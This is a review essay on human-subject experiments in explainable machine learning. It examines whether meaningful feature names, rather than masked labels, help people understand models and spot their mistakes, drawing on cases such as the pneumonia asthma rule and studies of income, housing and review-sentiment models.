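Kenny and colleagues tested whether language models could stand in for people in tests of explanations. They based one test on the blood-alcohol experiment, but the Widmark formula was probably in the models' training data, so they replaced it with invented relations between features called x1, x2 and so on. The people in the original experiment, unlike the models, could use what they knew about alcohol. A difference between their scores would still not measure the effect of names, because the participants and the relations also differed.

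A method used by Ma and colleagues would also be useful in experiments with people. To check that the benefit of names did not come from the layout of their prompts, they wrote a version in which the features appeared as x1, x2 and so on in both conditions. A separate key gave either each feature's real name or only its position in the list. They also replaced text values with codes, because a value such as "empty" could reveal what a feature was. In an experiment with people, both groups would read the same symbols, but only one group would know what they meant. Researchers could then change the key for a driving app without also changing the app's subject from driving to chemicals.

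## Whether names help people find a model's mistakes

In the mid-1990s, researchers tested several kinds of machine learning for predicting which pneumonia patients would die, so that hospitals could admit high-risk patients and treat the others at home. One system produced readable rules, including one that lowered a patient's predicted risk of death if they had a history of asthma. Caruana, Lou and colleagues call this rule counterintuitive in *Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (2015). Asthma and pneumonia both make it hard to breathe, so a clinician who reads the word "asthma" would expect the combination to be more dangerous than pneumonia alone.

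However, the pattern in the data was real. Hospitals usually sent pneumonia patients with asthma straight to intensive care, where treatment worked so well that they died less often than other pneumonia patients. In his talk *Transparent ML*, Caruana (2017) added that people with asthma often seek care sooner. In *The hidden risk of round numbers and sharp thresholds in clinical practice*, Lengerich, Caruana and colleagues (2025) found the pattern again in pneumonia records from 1989. After they adjusted for the other recorded risk factors, patients with a history of asthma had 20% lower odds of death, and the result did not depend on the type of model.

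The rule that asthma lowers risk correctly predicted who would die under the usual care. It was dangerous as a guide to who could safely stay at home, because people with asthma would have missed the treatment that kept them alive. More test data would not have exposed this problem, since the patients with asthma would have had the same treatment. To notice it, someone had to know what asthma was and how the hospital meant to use the predictions. A reader who saw only "x14 lowers risk" could not have told the rule apart from any other that worked well on past patients.

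The asthma rule also led the researchers to distrust their most accurate model, a neural network they couldn't read. On one dataset, the network had an 86% chance of ranking a patient who died as riskier than one who survived, compared with 77% for logistic regression, a simpler method that adds up weighted features. The researchers assumed that the network had learned the asthma pattern too, and they knew ways to fix that. They rejected the network because they couldn't tell what else might need fixing. Logistic regression had the same fault, but they could correct it by changing one number.

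The earlier project missed other patterns of this kind, even though its features had meaningful names. Caruana and colleagues found two of them later, when they built a readable model from the records of 14,199 patients. It also gave lower risks to people with chronic lung disease or a history of chest pain. "Chronic lung disease" is as clear a warning as "asthma", but a clear name helps only if someone looks at what the model does with the feature.

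The reader also has to know enough about the subject to recognize a mistake. In the 1989 data, the risk of death fell when a patient's serum creatinine rose above 5 mg/dL. According to Lengerich and colleagues, such a level indicates advanced kidney trouble, so a doctor would object to this pattern at once. Most other people would find the name "serum creatinine" no more informative than a label like "x14".

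### What an explanation can't convey

Nobody in the pneumonia project compared clinicians who saw the name "asthma" with clinicians who saw a symbol, but the formal argument by Chen and colleagues helps explain why the name mattered. A yes-or-no function divides all possible cases into two groups, so they call the true relation, f, the task decision boundary and the model, g, the model decision boundary. On a chart showing both boundaries, the model's errors are the cases that lie between them.

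Their theorem about finding these errors applies to people who have already seen the model's output. If they have no intuitions about the task, an explanation derived from the model alone gives them no more information about the correct answer or about whether the model is wrong.

The proof relies on the explanation being computed from g and the details of the case. Suppose the bank's model refuses an applicant and the explanation is "x2: −3". This explanation contains no information about f that g lacks. Chen and colleagues also assume that the output is the best answer g can give for the case, so nothing in the explanation can improve it. A person who knows nothing about lending therefore can't do better than to accept the output, and a team of this person and the model can't beat the model alone.

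The theorem has little practical importance for what Chen and colleagues call emulation tasks, such as identifying the topic of a text, in which people already know the right answer. They can compare the output with their own answer, so they don't need an explanation. Lending and pneumonia are discovery tasks, in which nobody knows the answer for certain.

A feature's name doesn't come from g, so it is not part of an explanation in this sense. It is useful because it lets people apply what they know about the world to the explanation. The theorem shows that people need some such knowledge to find errors in discovery tasks, but it doesn't show that this knowledge is enough.

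The easiest assumption to dispute is that the output is the model's best answer. In Caruana and colleagues' pneumonia model, the risk of death seemed to drop after age 100. They doubted that the drop was real because the data included very few people that old and the error bars were wide. A reader who knew how models generally go wrong could distrust that part of the graph even if age were labeled "x1". Direct information about errors could also help readers who don't know what a feature is. For example, Chen and colleagues suggest telling people how accurate the model is when it relies on a particular feature.

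### Education and age, or "feature A" and "feature B"

Chen and colleagues also ran an experiment in which 242 participants judged whether each of eight people earned more than \$50,000 a year. Participants saw a prediction, which they believed came from an AI but which the researchers had chosen, and an explanation that highlighted one of two features as the key one.

One group of 136 participants saw features named "education" and "age". The other 106 participants saw "feature A" and "feature B", with decimals in place of the values, so a 25-year-old with a master's degree appeared as 0.85 and 0.13. Participants agreed with 54.32% of the predictions when the features had meaningful names and 70.64% when they were masked, a highly significant difference.

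Before the task, the researchers asked the participants who would see feature names what they believed about income. Seventy of them believed, as expected, that income rises with education and age, and that education matters more. Half of the AI's predictions matched these beliefs and half conflicted with them, for example, a prediction that a young graduate had a low income.

The table shows how often these 70 people and the masked group agreed with each kind of prediction. The masked figures are reconstructed because Chen and colleagues list agreement rates of 39% to 49% for the individual masked cases, which can't be right if the average was 70.64%. The listed numbers match standard deviations, and converting them to agreement rates gives 62% to 81%, with an average of 70.64%.

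| AI's prediction | Highlighted feature | Named inputs | Masked inputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fits the beliefs | Education (A) | 91% | 75% |
| Fits the beliefs | Age (B) | 84% | 63% |
| Conflicts with the beliefs | Education (A) | 22% | 65% |
| Conflicts with the beliefs | Age (B) | 25% | 80% |

People who saw the names accepted 87% of the predictions that matched their beliefs and 24% of those that didn't. The masked group accepted 69% and 72%, so they hardly distinguished between the two.

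The people in the profiles were invented and had no real incomes, so this is not yet evidence that names help people find errors. If the predictions that fitted people's beliefs were right and the others wrong, readers with names would have rejected 76% of the wrong predictions and 13% of the right ones, a sensitivity (d′) of about 1.9. Masked readers would have scored about −0.1, which means they could barely tell right from wrong. But if the beliefs were false, the scores would be about −1.9 and 0.1, and names would have made readers much worse at finding errors. The beliefs may well be false in some of these cases, since a 23-year-old with a master's degree may have only just started work.

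Readers in the masked group still tended to expect features to have positive effects. They agreed with 78% of predictions that paired a high value of the highlighted feature with a high income, or a low value with a low income, and with 64% of the rest. People in the cue-learning experiments expected the same of unlabelled cues. This expectation could also explain another of the paper's findings. When a prediction fitted their beliefs, readers who saw names agreed with it 84% of the time if the explanation highlighted age, and 91% if it highlighted education. Chen and colleagues attribute the difference to people's intuitions about income, but it was larger in the masked group.

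The two groups also differed in more than the names. The masked group read that a neural network had combined education, age and other factors into features A and B, so these people may have thought the AI knew much more than they did. Only the group with names answered questions about education, age and income beforehand, which may have encouraged them to rely on their own views. Both differences could have widened the gap in agreement.

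### Overlooking an obvious mistake

The apartment experiments by Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues test whether meaningful names are enough to help people find a model's mistakes, since all 3,800 participants in the four experiments saw named features. Most people know that an apartment with one bedroom and three bathrooms is odd. Yet in three of the experiments, participants who could see how the model worked corrected its inflated price for such an apartment less than those who could not.

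Participants seem to have known enough to notice the model's mistakes. In the first experiment, those without a model estimated lower prices for the two odd apartments than those with one. Seeing the model's high prices apparently raised people's own estimates. But on ordinary apartments, the people who had a model were more accurate.

People who saw the black box guessed too low when predicting the model's estimates for the odd apartments, apparently because they assumed that it would allow for the strange layout. People likewise expected the reversed drink-driving app to give sensible results. Knowing about apartments therefore made people worse at predicting the model's estimates, though it may have helped them correct those estimates.

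Besides distraction by the extra detail, Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues considered another possible reason why seeing the model's workings did harm. People who could predict the model's high price might have stuck too closely to their own prediction when they estimated the real price. The third experiment, with about 1,000 people, fits both explanations. Participants priced every apartment before they knew there would be a model, and seeing its workings then did no detectable harm.

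The fourth experiment, with 800 people, supports distraction as the explanation. Participants didn't have to predict the model's output, so they could not have been sticking to such a prediction, but those who saw the model's workings still corrected it less. Even with the on-screen note about the odd layout, they may still have been at some disadvantage on the stranger of two apartments, which had three bathrooms in 350 square feet (p = 0.10).

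A group with masked inputs would fairly clearly have missed that the combination was unusual, because x1 = 1 and x2 = 3 does not look odd without the feature names. A computer could still warn them that it was rare, and they might then trust the model less, but they would not know whether the model's price was too high or too low.

### Less obvious faults

The extra bathrooms are easy to recognise as a fault once somebody points them out, but a model can also be inaccurate without doing anything absurd. In *Challenging common interpretability assumptions in feature attribution explanations*, 796 people compared pairs of models that predicted the price of Airbnb rentals in New York. One model in each pair was trained on New York listings, and the other, which was less accurate, was trained on Los Angeles listings. Participants saw bar charts that named the most important features, such as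 the number of bedrooms, and chose the model they thought would be more accurate.

Participants were right 51% to 62% of the time, depending on the type of explanation, compared with 50% for guessing. Another group saw bars of random lengths and was right 55% of the time, perhaps because the screen also showed a prediction error for each model. The names probably helped little because a model of Los Angeles prices can use bedrooms and review scores in ways that also look reasonable for New York.

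In *Can Conversational XAI Improve User Performance?*, Kruschel, Rosenberger and colleagues (2026) measured error detection more directly. They trained a model of hourly bicycle rentals on too little data, which raised its average error from about 80 rentals to about 130 and produced strange patterns, such as higher demand in strong winds. The other features, including temperature, humidity and time of day, were just as familiar. The 42 participants knew the model was imperfect. They studied graphs of each feature's effect and made 16 practice predictions with feedback, half of them for cases the model got badly wrong. They could also get help from either a chatbot or a page of written questions and answers.

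Participants then made new predictions without help or feedback. Their predictions were off by 99 rentals on average and the model's by 121, so they corrected some of its errors. They did less well at identifying where the model went wrong. Given six options, such as different ranges of wind speed, the chatbot group chose the right one 34% of the time and the other group 31%, compared with 17% for guessing. On five-option questions about how the model behaved, the chatbot group scored 50% and the other group 47%.

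If people guessed whenever they didn't know, these scores mean they knew about 35% of the answers about the model's behaviour and 20% of those about its errors. The second figure would be lower if finding errors takes extra knowledge, but the two sets of questions may not have been equally hard.

The bicycle study doesn't measure how much of this success came from the names, because it had no group that got the same practice with masked names. Kruschel and colleagues acknowledge that they can't separate what people learned about the model from what they already knew about cycling, or from simple rules they picked up during practice. People given masked names could also have learned from the feedback that the model tends to overestimate when x4 is high.

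### Surprising words that are good evidence

In all these studies, names help most when they make people suspicious of something false. But they can also make people suspicious of things that are true and surprising, as may have happened to the child-welfare expert who doubted that missing dates of birth could be linked to lower risk.

Qu, Arguello and Wang (2024) studied such cases in *Why is "Problems" Predictive of Positive Sentiment?*. They trained simple models to tell one-star Amazon reviews from five-star ones by the words they contain. "Problems" was a sign of a good review, because satisfied customers write that they had no problems. In reviews of car products, "fit" was a sign of a bad review, because people complain when a part doesn't fit but rarely praise one that does.

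Qu and colleagues showed 300 people four such words each and asked whether each word pointed to a positive or a negative review. People who had no help were right 50% of the time, no better than chance, although they knew what every word meant. Only 25% of their answers both gave the right direction and accepted that an AI should treat the word as strong evidence. The researchers picked the words for being unintuitive. Some seemed to point the wrong way, and others didn't seem to point either way. These figures therefore don't show how often ordinary feature names fail.

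Five other groups of 50 people had aids. One group saw a pie chart of how many positive and negative reviews contained the word, another saw 25 positive and 25 negative reviews, and a third saw a list of common phrases, such as "no more problems" and "problems with". The other two groups saw the pie chart and one of the other aids. The table shows where each group did significantly better than people with no aid. The last column is about whether people could give valid examples of how reviewers might use the word in that way.

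| Aid | Right direction | Accepted the word as evidence | Gave valid examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pie chart | yes | yes | no |
| Reviews | no | yes | yes |
| Phrases | yes | no (p = 0.056) | yes |
| Pie chart and reviews | yes | yes | no |
| Pie chart and phrases | yes | yes | yes |

The pie chart with phrases was the only aid that improved all three. The pie chart alone led people to the right answer quickly, but they did not find it significantly more understandable, helpful or trustworthy than having no aid. Reviews alone didn't help people find the right direction, perhaps because equal numbers of positive and negative reviews don't show which kind is more common. None of the aids made people significantly more confident.

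Showing data beside a name can therefore correct a mistaken objection to a feature. But every word in the main task was good evidence, so the right answer was always to accept it, and a person who believed whatever the pie chart showed would have scored well. The study would also have needed words that predicted well by accident, which people should have rejected, to test whether the aids made people better at judging features or just more willing to accept them. Qu and colleagues warn that numbers alone may persuade people that a model is right without their understanding why.

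Asking people for reasons is not a complete safeguard either. In an earlier experiment by Schuff and others, which Qu and colleagues cite, people saw reviews with randomly highlighted words and invented incorrect explanations for why those words mattered. People can use a meaningful name to make up a false justification as well as a false objection, which is hard to do with a name like x2.

For the asthma rule, a pie chart of deaths among pneumonia patients with and without asthma would have confirmed that those with asthma died less often. A clinician who had rightly objected to the rule might then have withdrawn the objection. The same could happen with newer data. *Significant association between asthma and a lower risk of mortality*, a meta-analysis of COVID-19 patients in Spain, found that those with asthma had 22% lower odds of death. Someone who knows what asthma is has good reason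 to ask whether treatment explains this too, but can't tell from the name or the death rate.

Clinicians would need data about how the relation arose, much as the phrases showed people how reviewers use "problems". For pneumonia, this could be the share of patients with asthma who went to intensive care. Lengerich and colleagues plotted treatment alongside risk, using more recent hospital records. At very high levels of creatinine, the risk of death fell and doctors used more continuous renal replacement therapy, which filters the blood when the kidneys fail. A doctor who saw both graphs would have good reason to think that the fall was real and that withholding treatment because of it would be dangerous.

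## Studies that mask every input to remove prior knowledge

Clinicians need to know what asthma is to judge a pneumonia model. But a researcher comparing two ways of presenting a model may prefer participants who know nothing about its features, because prior knowledge could hide the difference between the two. Suppose people have to predict the bank's decisions from either a points table or a tree diagram. Anyone who already expects the bank to refuse people who have missed payments will often be right without reading either.

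The formula (1 − w)r + wp shows roughly how much this matters. Suppose people who read the tree are right 80% of the time and people who read the table are right 70% of the time. If both groups answer from belief in 40% of cases (w = 0.4), the gap shrinks from 10 points to 6. Masking the inputs reduces w to 0, so the researcher sees the full 10-point gap.

*Does Explanation Correctness Matter?* describes earlier work in which people classified images with the help of highlighted areas. They often succeeded even when the wrong areas were highlighted, apparently because they recognised what was in the picture. To keep prior knowledge from affecting results in this way, many researchers mask the inputs for all participants, using letters, invented words or fictional worlds.

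### How the form of a model affects calculation

Slack and colleagues recruited 1,000 people and analysed the answers of the 930 who passed a simple addition check and said they had really tried. Each person worked with three kinds of model in random order: a decision tree, which is a branching diagram of questions about the inputs; logistic regression, which adds up weighted inputs; and a neural network, which does this several times in layers. The models had two to five inputs, with names like a, b and c.

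Participants first calculated a model's output for one case. The researchers then changed one input slightly, for example from −85 to −89, and asked for the new output without providing blanks for redoing the sum. A guess had a 50% chance of being right on each question.

| Model | First case right | Changed case right | Both right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decision tree | 77% | 77% | 64% |
| Logistic regression | 64% | 62% | 46% |
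| Neural network | 60% | 54% | 36% |

Trees were significantly easier than the other two models on both questions. People did no better than chance on the changed case with the neural network. The layout may explain some of the difference, since people followed the trees on a diagram but filled in worksheets for the other models.

Slack and colleagues treat these tasks as a minimum standard, so a model people can't work through doesn't count as interpretable. But a model that fails this test when its inputs are labelled with letters might pass if they had meaningful names. Their example of a user is a defence lawyer checking a client's risk score, who would presumably know what the inputs were. If "a" were the client's age, the lawyer might have a good idea which way a small change would move the score.

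*Human Evaluation of Models Built for Interpretability* (Lage, Chen and colleagues, 2019) is the published account of the experiments with meals and medicines for aliens. It compared versions of one kind of model, a list of if-then rules, that differed in the length of the list and of its lines, the number of newly defined concepts, and how often the same terms came up. The researchers recruited 900 people but kept only the 367 who got a set of practice questions right and didn't take too long over any question. The results therefore describe people who were already fairly good at following rules.

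New concepts slowed people down most, by up to about 20 seconds. Longer lists and lines added around 10 seconds, and repeated terms a few seconds at most. None of these changes significantly affected accuracy, perhaps because the researchers had told people to put accuracy before speed.

People were slower when a new concept had its own name than when the rules spelled out its definition each time. The difference was about 13 seconds with medicines and 8 with meals. Poorly chosen names could explain why this result seems to conflict with the programming experiments, in which well-named steps sometimes helped. In an example from the earlier version by Narayanan and colleagues, "windy" meant that the alien was coughing or checking the news, a definition the name does not help people remember. Lage and colleagues suggest repeating the test with more familiar concepts.

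In software engineering, a "feature" is an option in a family of products, and a feature model is a diagram showing which options can go together. Feature models are not machine-learning models, but reading one also means applying rules to named items. In *An Empirical Eye-Tracking Study of Feature Model Comprehension*, Rezaei Sepasi, Nezami Balouchi and colleagues (2022) replaced all the names in 24 real diagrams with letters, because they thought names might help or hurt depending on what people knew. Seventeen participants had to say whether particular combinations of options were allowed.

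The video that taught participants to read the diagrams used a laptop with named parts as its example, which illustrates both possibilities. A laptop with a touchscreen had to come with a pen, which is easy to remember. But a laptop with a Core i7 processor could not have 16 gigabytes of memory, and someone who knows about computers might overlook such an odd rule.

With letters instead of names, participants got 284 of the 408 answers right, or 70%. Neither the number of options nor the number of extra rules affected accuracy alone, but their combination did. On diagrams with extra rules, 48% of people's glances went to the diagram when they answered wrongly, compared with 39% when they answered correctly. When they were correct, they looked more at the question and the rules. Names might change this pattern by making rules easier to remember, so that people search for them less, but the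 experiment didn't test a version with names.

### Learning what a model does from its explanations

Masking can also show whether people learn anything from an explanation when they have no prior beliefs to rely on. In *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?*, 200 people looked at line graphs with unlabelled axes. A simulated AI put each graph in class A if a certain stretch contained a peak and in class B if it contained a valley. Highlighting was meant to mark that stretch, but its accuracy differed between four groups of participants. Participants practised on 20 graphs with feedback and then predicted the AI's answer for 20 more.

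| Overlap between highlighting and the right stretch | Mean simulation accuracy |
|---|---|
| 100% | 69.0% |
| 85% | 62.5% |
| 70% | 54.4% |
| 55% | 52.5% |

The two lowest groups did significantly worse than the group with fully correct highlighting, while the result for the 85% group was inconclusive. Even in the best group, only 23 of 51 people got at least 80% right, and many of the others scored close to chance. Only 12 of those 23 could describe the rule correctly. The researchers say that expertise could "compensate for or amplify" the effect of a bad explanation. A cardiologist reading a heart trace might ignore misplaced highlighting or find a reason why it made sense.

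Nofshin, Brown and colleagues (2024), in *A Sim2Real Approach for Identifying Task-Relevant Properties in Interpretable Machine Learning*, also used alien medicine. Their aliens had imaginary traits, such as "glow", and an explanation listed how strongly each trait counted. The researchers even presented the explanations as advice from an "alien researcher", so that people's trust in AI would not affect the results. They first ran the experiment on simulated users, which needed only numbers, and added the traits to make the task accessible to real people. (Even "glow" may not be a perfect mask, because someone could assume that a glowing alien is healthy.)

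The best kind of explanation depended on the question. People were best at judging whether a doctor had relied on a forbidden trait when the explanation followed the model as closely as possible. For judging whether a change would raise or lower an alien's risk score, explanations that stayed the same for similar aliens worked better than ones that listed few traits.

The simulated users had predicted 17 differences of this kind. Seven held for real users, and 13 held among the better-scoring half. Only 156 of the 287 recruits passed the comprehension checks, which left about ten people per group. With groups that small, a difference must be about 1.25 standard deviations for an experiment to have an 80% chance of detecting it, so the other predictions may still be right.

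### Changing the subject without changing the names

Lage and colleagues ran every experiment with both meals and medicines, and the results were much the same, though the sizes of the effects varied. Of the 21 effects that were significant in at least one setting, 19 clearly went in the same direction in both, and the other two were inconclusive in one setting.

The researchers varied the subject and how serious a mistake would seem, so this is not evidence that names make no difference. In both settings, the inputs were ordinary words, such as "weekend" or "sore throat", and nobody could have known how they affected an alien. The researchers also gave everyone a list explaining which foods were grains and which drugs were antibiotics.

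Narayanan and colleagues come a little closer to comparing familiar with unfamiliar material. They used exactly the same logic for recipes, which they call "familiar", and medicines, which they call "unfamiliar". Among 600 recruits, the trends were again similar, although people were less satisfied with the explanations about medicines. The researchers suggest that people felt worse about making mistakes in medicine. This is some evidence that the same kinds of complexity cause trouble whether people read about spices or invented drugs, but the experiment can't show what happens when people have beliefs about the rule itself.

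A more recent experiment also reports no effect of subject matter, but it didn't mask any inputs. In *The Dual Role of Abstracting over the Irrelevant in Symbolic Explanations*, Saribatur, Langer and Schmid (2026) taught people rules about flowers, mushrooms and cacti, using everyday feature names such as "height" and "spines". The outcomes were deliberately neutral, such as whether a cactus grows slowly, so most people would have had no strong opinion about the rules.

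Participants saw two explained examples of each kind of plant or fungus and then classified six new ones. Four groups saw different explanations. People were more accurate when the explanations grouped details that had the same effect, such as "water or mud", than when the explanations listed everything. People were faster when the explanations also left out irrelevant details.

Saribatur and colleagues say in one sentence, without statistics, that they saw no effect of the domain. All 99 people worked with all three domains, so the experiment could have detected a fairly small difference in difficulty between two domains, about 0.28 standard deviations of the difference between a person's two scores. But the three domains (flowers, mushrooms and cacti) are about equally familiar to most people. The experiment could not have detected an effect of masking, because nobody saw masked features.

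The study also had little chance of showing that the best explanation depends on the domain. The groups were very uneven, with 19, 19, 15 and 44 people (which adds up to 97, not 99). Even within one domain, a difference between the two groups of 19 would have to be about 0.9 standard deviations to have an 80% chance of being significant. The researchers asked people how well they knew the terms and the three subjects, but they don't report whether those who knew more did better.

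### Mistakes that masked readers can't find

Lage and colleagues begin their paper with the asthma rule, as an example of why people need to be able to read models. But participants in their experiments could not have caught that kind of mistake, because the tasks were chosen to require no outside knowledge. The researchers leave error-finding to future work.

The same problem affects questions about fairness. Lage and colleagues asked people whether a recommendation would still be right if, for instance, "hoarse" became "anxious", and compared this to checking whether a model would treat somebody of another race or gender in the same way. Both tasks need the same reasoning, but someone checking a real model must also realise that race is a feature worth changing. Nofshin and colleagues told participants which trait was forbidden, whereas a bank employee might have to work out that a postcode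 can stand in for ethnicity. Nobody could do that if the postcode appeared as "x5".

In some masked experiments, the model makes no mistakes for people to find. Slack and colleagues made their artificial data so simple that every model could reach 100% accuracy on test cases. In the experiment with line graphs, the AI was always right by design. The researchers propose making the AI wrong in some cases to see whether people notice when an accurate explanation reveals a bad rule.

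### Whether the same explanations would win with names

The best argument for masking is that it isolates one cause. If no participant has prior knowledge of the inputs and one group does better, the explanation or the form of the model is probably the reason. The researcher can also control exactly how accurate an explanation is, which is rarely possible with real data. The results also apply fairly directly to people who don't understand a model's features, such as a patient reading about serum creatinine.

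The main objection is that the ranking of explanations may change once people see the names. This could happen if people rely more on their beliefs when an explanation is hard to read. In the earlier example, people were 80% accurate with the tree and 70% with the table when names were masked. Suppose that with names, they answer from belief in 10% of cases with the tree and 60% with the table. If their beliefs match the model 95% of the time, they score about 82% with the tree and 85% with the table, which reverses the masked ranking. If their beliefs match only 30% of the time, they score 75% with the tree and 46% with the table, so the masked ranking holds.

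None of the masked experiments described here repeated its comparison with the names restored, but a few other results bear on the objection. Adelman's experiment on feedback supports it, because telling people how the cues related to the outcome lost its advantage when the labels already suggested the relationship. An experiment that used only masked labels would have overstated how much that information helps people who can read the labels.

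Celar and Byrne found no significant change of this kind between alcohol and chemicals, but their two types of explanation had similar effects to begin with, so there was little difference to reverse.

In *Human-in-the-Loop Interpretability Prior*, Lage reports that different measures of a model's simplicity tended to suit people best on different datasets. The datasets may have differed in structure as well as subject, so this doesn't show that feature names were responsible.

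A direct test would need to test both explanations with named and with masked inputs. Suppose one explanation is better by 0.4 standard deviations when inputs are masked and no better when they are named. Detecting the advantage with masked inputs alone would take about 200 people in two groups, but detecting that the advantage disappears with named inputs would take nearly 800 in four groups. Testing the same people in all four conditions, with matched models, would reduce this to about 100 if the correlation between a person's scores were 0.5.

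## What users say about features: ratings, interviews and thinking aloud

Researchers can also ask people directly what they think of a model's features. Zytek and colleagues based their argument about interpretable features on work in five fields, including child welfare. The child-welfare model used more than 400 features to give each report of possible abuse a risk score from 1 to 20. Social workers saw how much each feature contributed to the score, and most of their confusion and distrust was about the features, not the type of model or explanation. These features already had names in ordinary English, so Zytek and colleagues treat a readable name as a bare minimum.

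### Readable names for obscure quantities

The table shows the properties in their classification that have most to do with names.

| Property | What it requires | Example that lacks it |
|---|---|---|
| Readable | Words and codes that users know | x12 |
| Human-worded | The wording that users find most natural | The child has siblings: FALSE |
| Understandable | A real-world quantity that users can reason about | log(humidity) |
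| Meaningful | A reason to think the feature is related to the outcome | Parents missing date of birth |
| Simulatable | Enough information to recalculate the value from raw data | Test grade over time |

Most people know what 80% humidity feels like, but hardly anyone has a feel for the natural logarithm of 80, which is about 4.4. "Test grade over time" uses familiar words, but it could mean the slope of a student's grades or the gap between the latest grade and the average. For a student with grades of 40, 70, 80 and 60, the slope is +7 points per test and the gap is −2.5, so two people reading the same name could disagree about whether the student is improving.

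Experiments with named inputs have mostly used simple features such as age, education or units of alcohol. Their results may not hold for a model with many features like "test grade over time", because people can tell from such a name what the feature is about but not what a high value means.

Better wording solves some of these problems. The social workers preferred "the child has no siblings" to the version in the table. In other fields, users wanted to see the data behind a feature as well as its name. Security analysts found the original network records more useful than the features calculated from them, and doctors wanted to see a patient's pulse readings beside the average.

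Making features easier to understand can also hide a model's faults. Zytek and colleagues imagine a developer who includes race in a broad feature called "socioeconomic factors". People might find the name clear and never discover that the model penalises Black defendants.

### Rating how well people understand a feature

Rossberg and colleagues developed the Feature Understandability Scale to measure how well users think they understand each feature. Users rate eight statements about a numerical feature, or nine about a feature with categories, from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree). Most of the statements are about meaning and measurement, such as "I know what this feature measures". The last three are about the feature's link to the outcome: whether the model should use it, whether it is important and whether its influence is fair. The feature's score is the average of everyone's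 ratings.

In a test of the scale, 1,440 people each rated three of nine features used in hiring, medicine and lending. In both halves of the sample, the statements fell into the same two groups, one about the feature's meaning and the other about its link to the outcome. For numerical features, the correlation between ratings on the two groups was only about 0.5, which means many people felt they understood a feature but didn't think it belonged in the model, or the reverse.

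The scale can detect when a familiar name stands for an unfamiliar quantity. Its sample question is about a credit score that ranges from 18.4 to 118.65, and a customer could know what a credit score is without knowing whether 56.95 is a good one.

A high score does not mean that people could spot a model's mistakes. A focus group suggested asking people whether they knew how a change in a feature's value would affect the outcome, and gave the example of debt and mortgages, but the final version has no such statement. People also rate the features before anyone has built the model, so "missed payment" would get the same score whether the bank's model subtracted 3 points for it or added 3.

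The statements about the outcome also mix understanding with approval. Someone who knows exactly why a lender uses postcodes may still think this is unfair, which would lower the postcode's score.

### Choosing features that people understand

Rossberg and colleagues then used the scale to choose a model's features. *Improving Explanations* (Rossberg, Kleinberg and colleagues, 2026) reported a first attempt in July, without asking users to evaluate the results. Their follow-up that August, *Integrating Feature Understandability into Feature Selection for Human-Centred Tabular Explanations* (2026), collected about 30 ratings for every feature in two datasets, one about which telephone customers switch companies and the other about which patients smoke.

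They built two five-feature models for each dataset. One used the five features most useful for prediction. The other used the five features that people had rated most understandable among the eight or nine most useful.

| | Most useful five | Useful and understandable five |
|---|---|---|
| Telephone features | length of custom, online backup, online security, tech support, contract | internet service, tech support, total charges, monthly charges, contract |
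| Average understandability | 3.96 | 4.16 |
| Balanced accuracy | 75.35% | 75.25% |
| Smoking features | Gtp (a liver enzyme), serum creatinine, height, gender, haemoglobin | height, age, gender, haemoglobin, weight |
| Average understandability | 3.54 | 3.79 |
| Balanced accuracy | 75.40% | 75.54% |

Balanced accuracy averages the model's success rates for the two outcomes, such as customers who leave and customers who stay. It hardly changed with the more understandable features. The limit of five features lowered it more. A smoking model with all 24 features averaged 83.1%, even though the researchers had not tuned it as they had the smaller ones. Most of the accuracy lost in the smaller smoking models came from limiting the number of features to keep the explanation short, rather than from using familiar names.

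The researchers recruited 126 people to evaluate written explanations from the models, and kept the answers of 119. Of these, 59 rated explanations one at a time on ten statements, for a total score between 10 and 50. Explanations with more understandable features scored 1.03 points higher for the telephone customer data and 0.08 points higher for the smoking data, but neither difference was significant. Rossberg and colleagues suggest that the sample may have been too small. However, the 95% confidence intervals exclude an advantage of more than about 2.5 points for the telephone data and 1 point for the smoking data, so any benefit to these ratings was probably modest.

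The other 60 people saw two explanations of the same prediction side by side and chose the one they understood better. They chose the one with more understandable features in 185 of 300 comparisons for telephone customers and 200 of 300 for smokers. After allowing for differences between participants, the estimated probabilities of choosing it were 64.5% and 71.5%, both significantly above 50%. The two methods may have given different results because a direct choice can reveal a slight preference that a questionnaire misses.

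Neither group had to predict the model's output or find a mistake. The study therefore shows that people prefer explanations with these features, but not that they understand the models any better. Rossberg and colleagues recommend measuring objective comprehension next. The study also did not test the effect of masking feature names. Each person saw both kinds of explanation, but every feature had its ordinary name and the two kinds came from different models.

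### What people do with their beliefs

Ratings don't show how people use a feature when they have a prediction in front of them. For *Understanding the Role of Human Intuition on Reliance in Human-AI Decision-Making*, Chen, Liao and colleagues (2023) asked 26 people to think aloud as they decided whether to accept an AI's predictions. Half of the participants judged whether someone earned more than \$50,000, and the other half guessed people's professions from their online biographies. A different team ran the study that replaced education and age with "feature A" and "feature B".

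Each participant first judged 16 cases alone, then judged them again with the AI's predictions, six of which were wrong. For eight cases, they saw a feature-based explanation, which used bars or coloured words to show how much each feature counted. For the other eight, they saw an example-based explanation, which showed the two most similar cases from the training data, with the AI's predictions for them and the right answers.

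With feature-based explanations, people compared the AI's weights with their own beliefs. One participant agreed that age mattered but was "surprised by the magnitude". Others considered how features worked together. One doubted that self-employment would make much difference in a trade. Another saw that the AI had used the word "university" in a biography but not "adjunct", and concluded that the person was not mainly a professor. Some people inferred features that were not listed. They combined age, education and occupation into a career stage, then objected that the AI had given age too little weight. People could not reason this way if the features were named only x1, x2 and x3.

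The same knowledge could lead people to accept an explanation. When the AI predicted "professor" and highlighted medical words, one participant decided that the person might be a medical professor and accepted the explanation.

With example-based explanations, people used their beliefs mainly to decide whether the cases were really alike. One thought the difference between an associate and a bachelor's degree was too important to ignore at the age of the people being compared. Another noticed that a similar biography mentioned the same organisation, learned from it that the organisation was a sign of teaching, and changed their answer from psychologist to teacher.

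The clearest warning was that the AI had been wrong about both similar cases. A reader with masked inputs could see this too, because it takes only the AI's predictions and the right answers, but would find it much harder to judge whether the cases were similar in ways that mattered.

| Accuracy | Alone | With feature-based explanations | With example-based explanations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Income | 61.1% | 60.6% | 71.1% |
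| Profession | 60.0% | 64.4% | 71.2% |

The AI alone was right in 62.5% of these cases, so people with example-based explanations did better than either the AI or people working alone. Feature-based explanations helped when the AI was right and hurt when it was wrong. When the AI was wrong and participants had originally been right, they kept their right answer only 43% of the time for income and 41% for professions with feature-based explanations, compared with 50% and 75% with examples.

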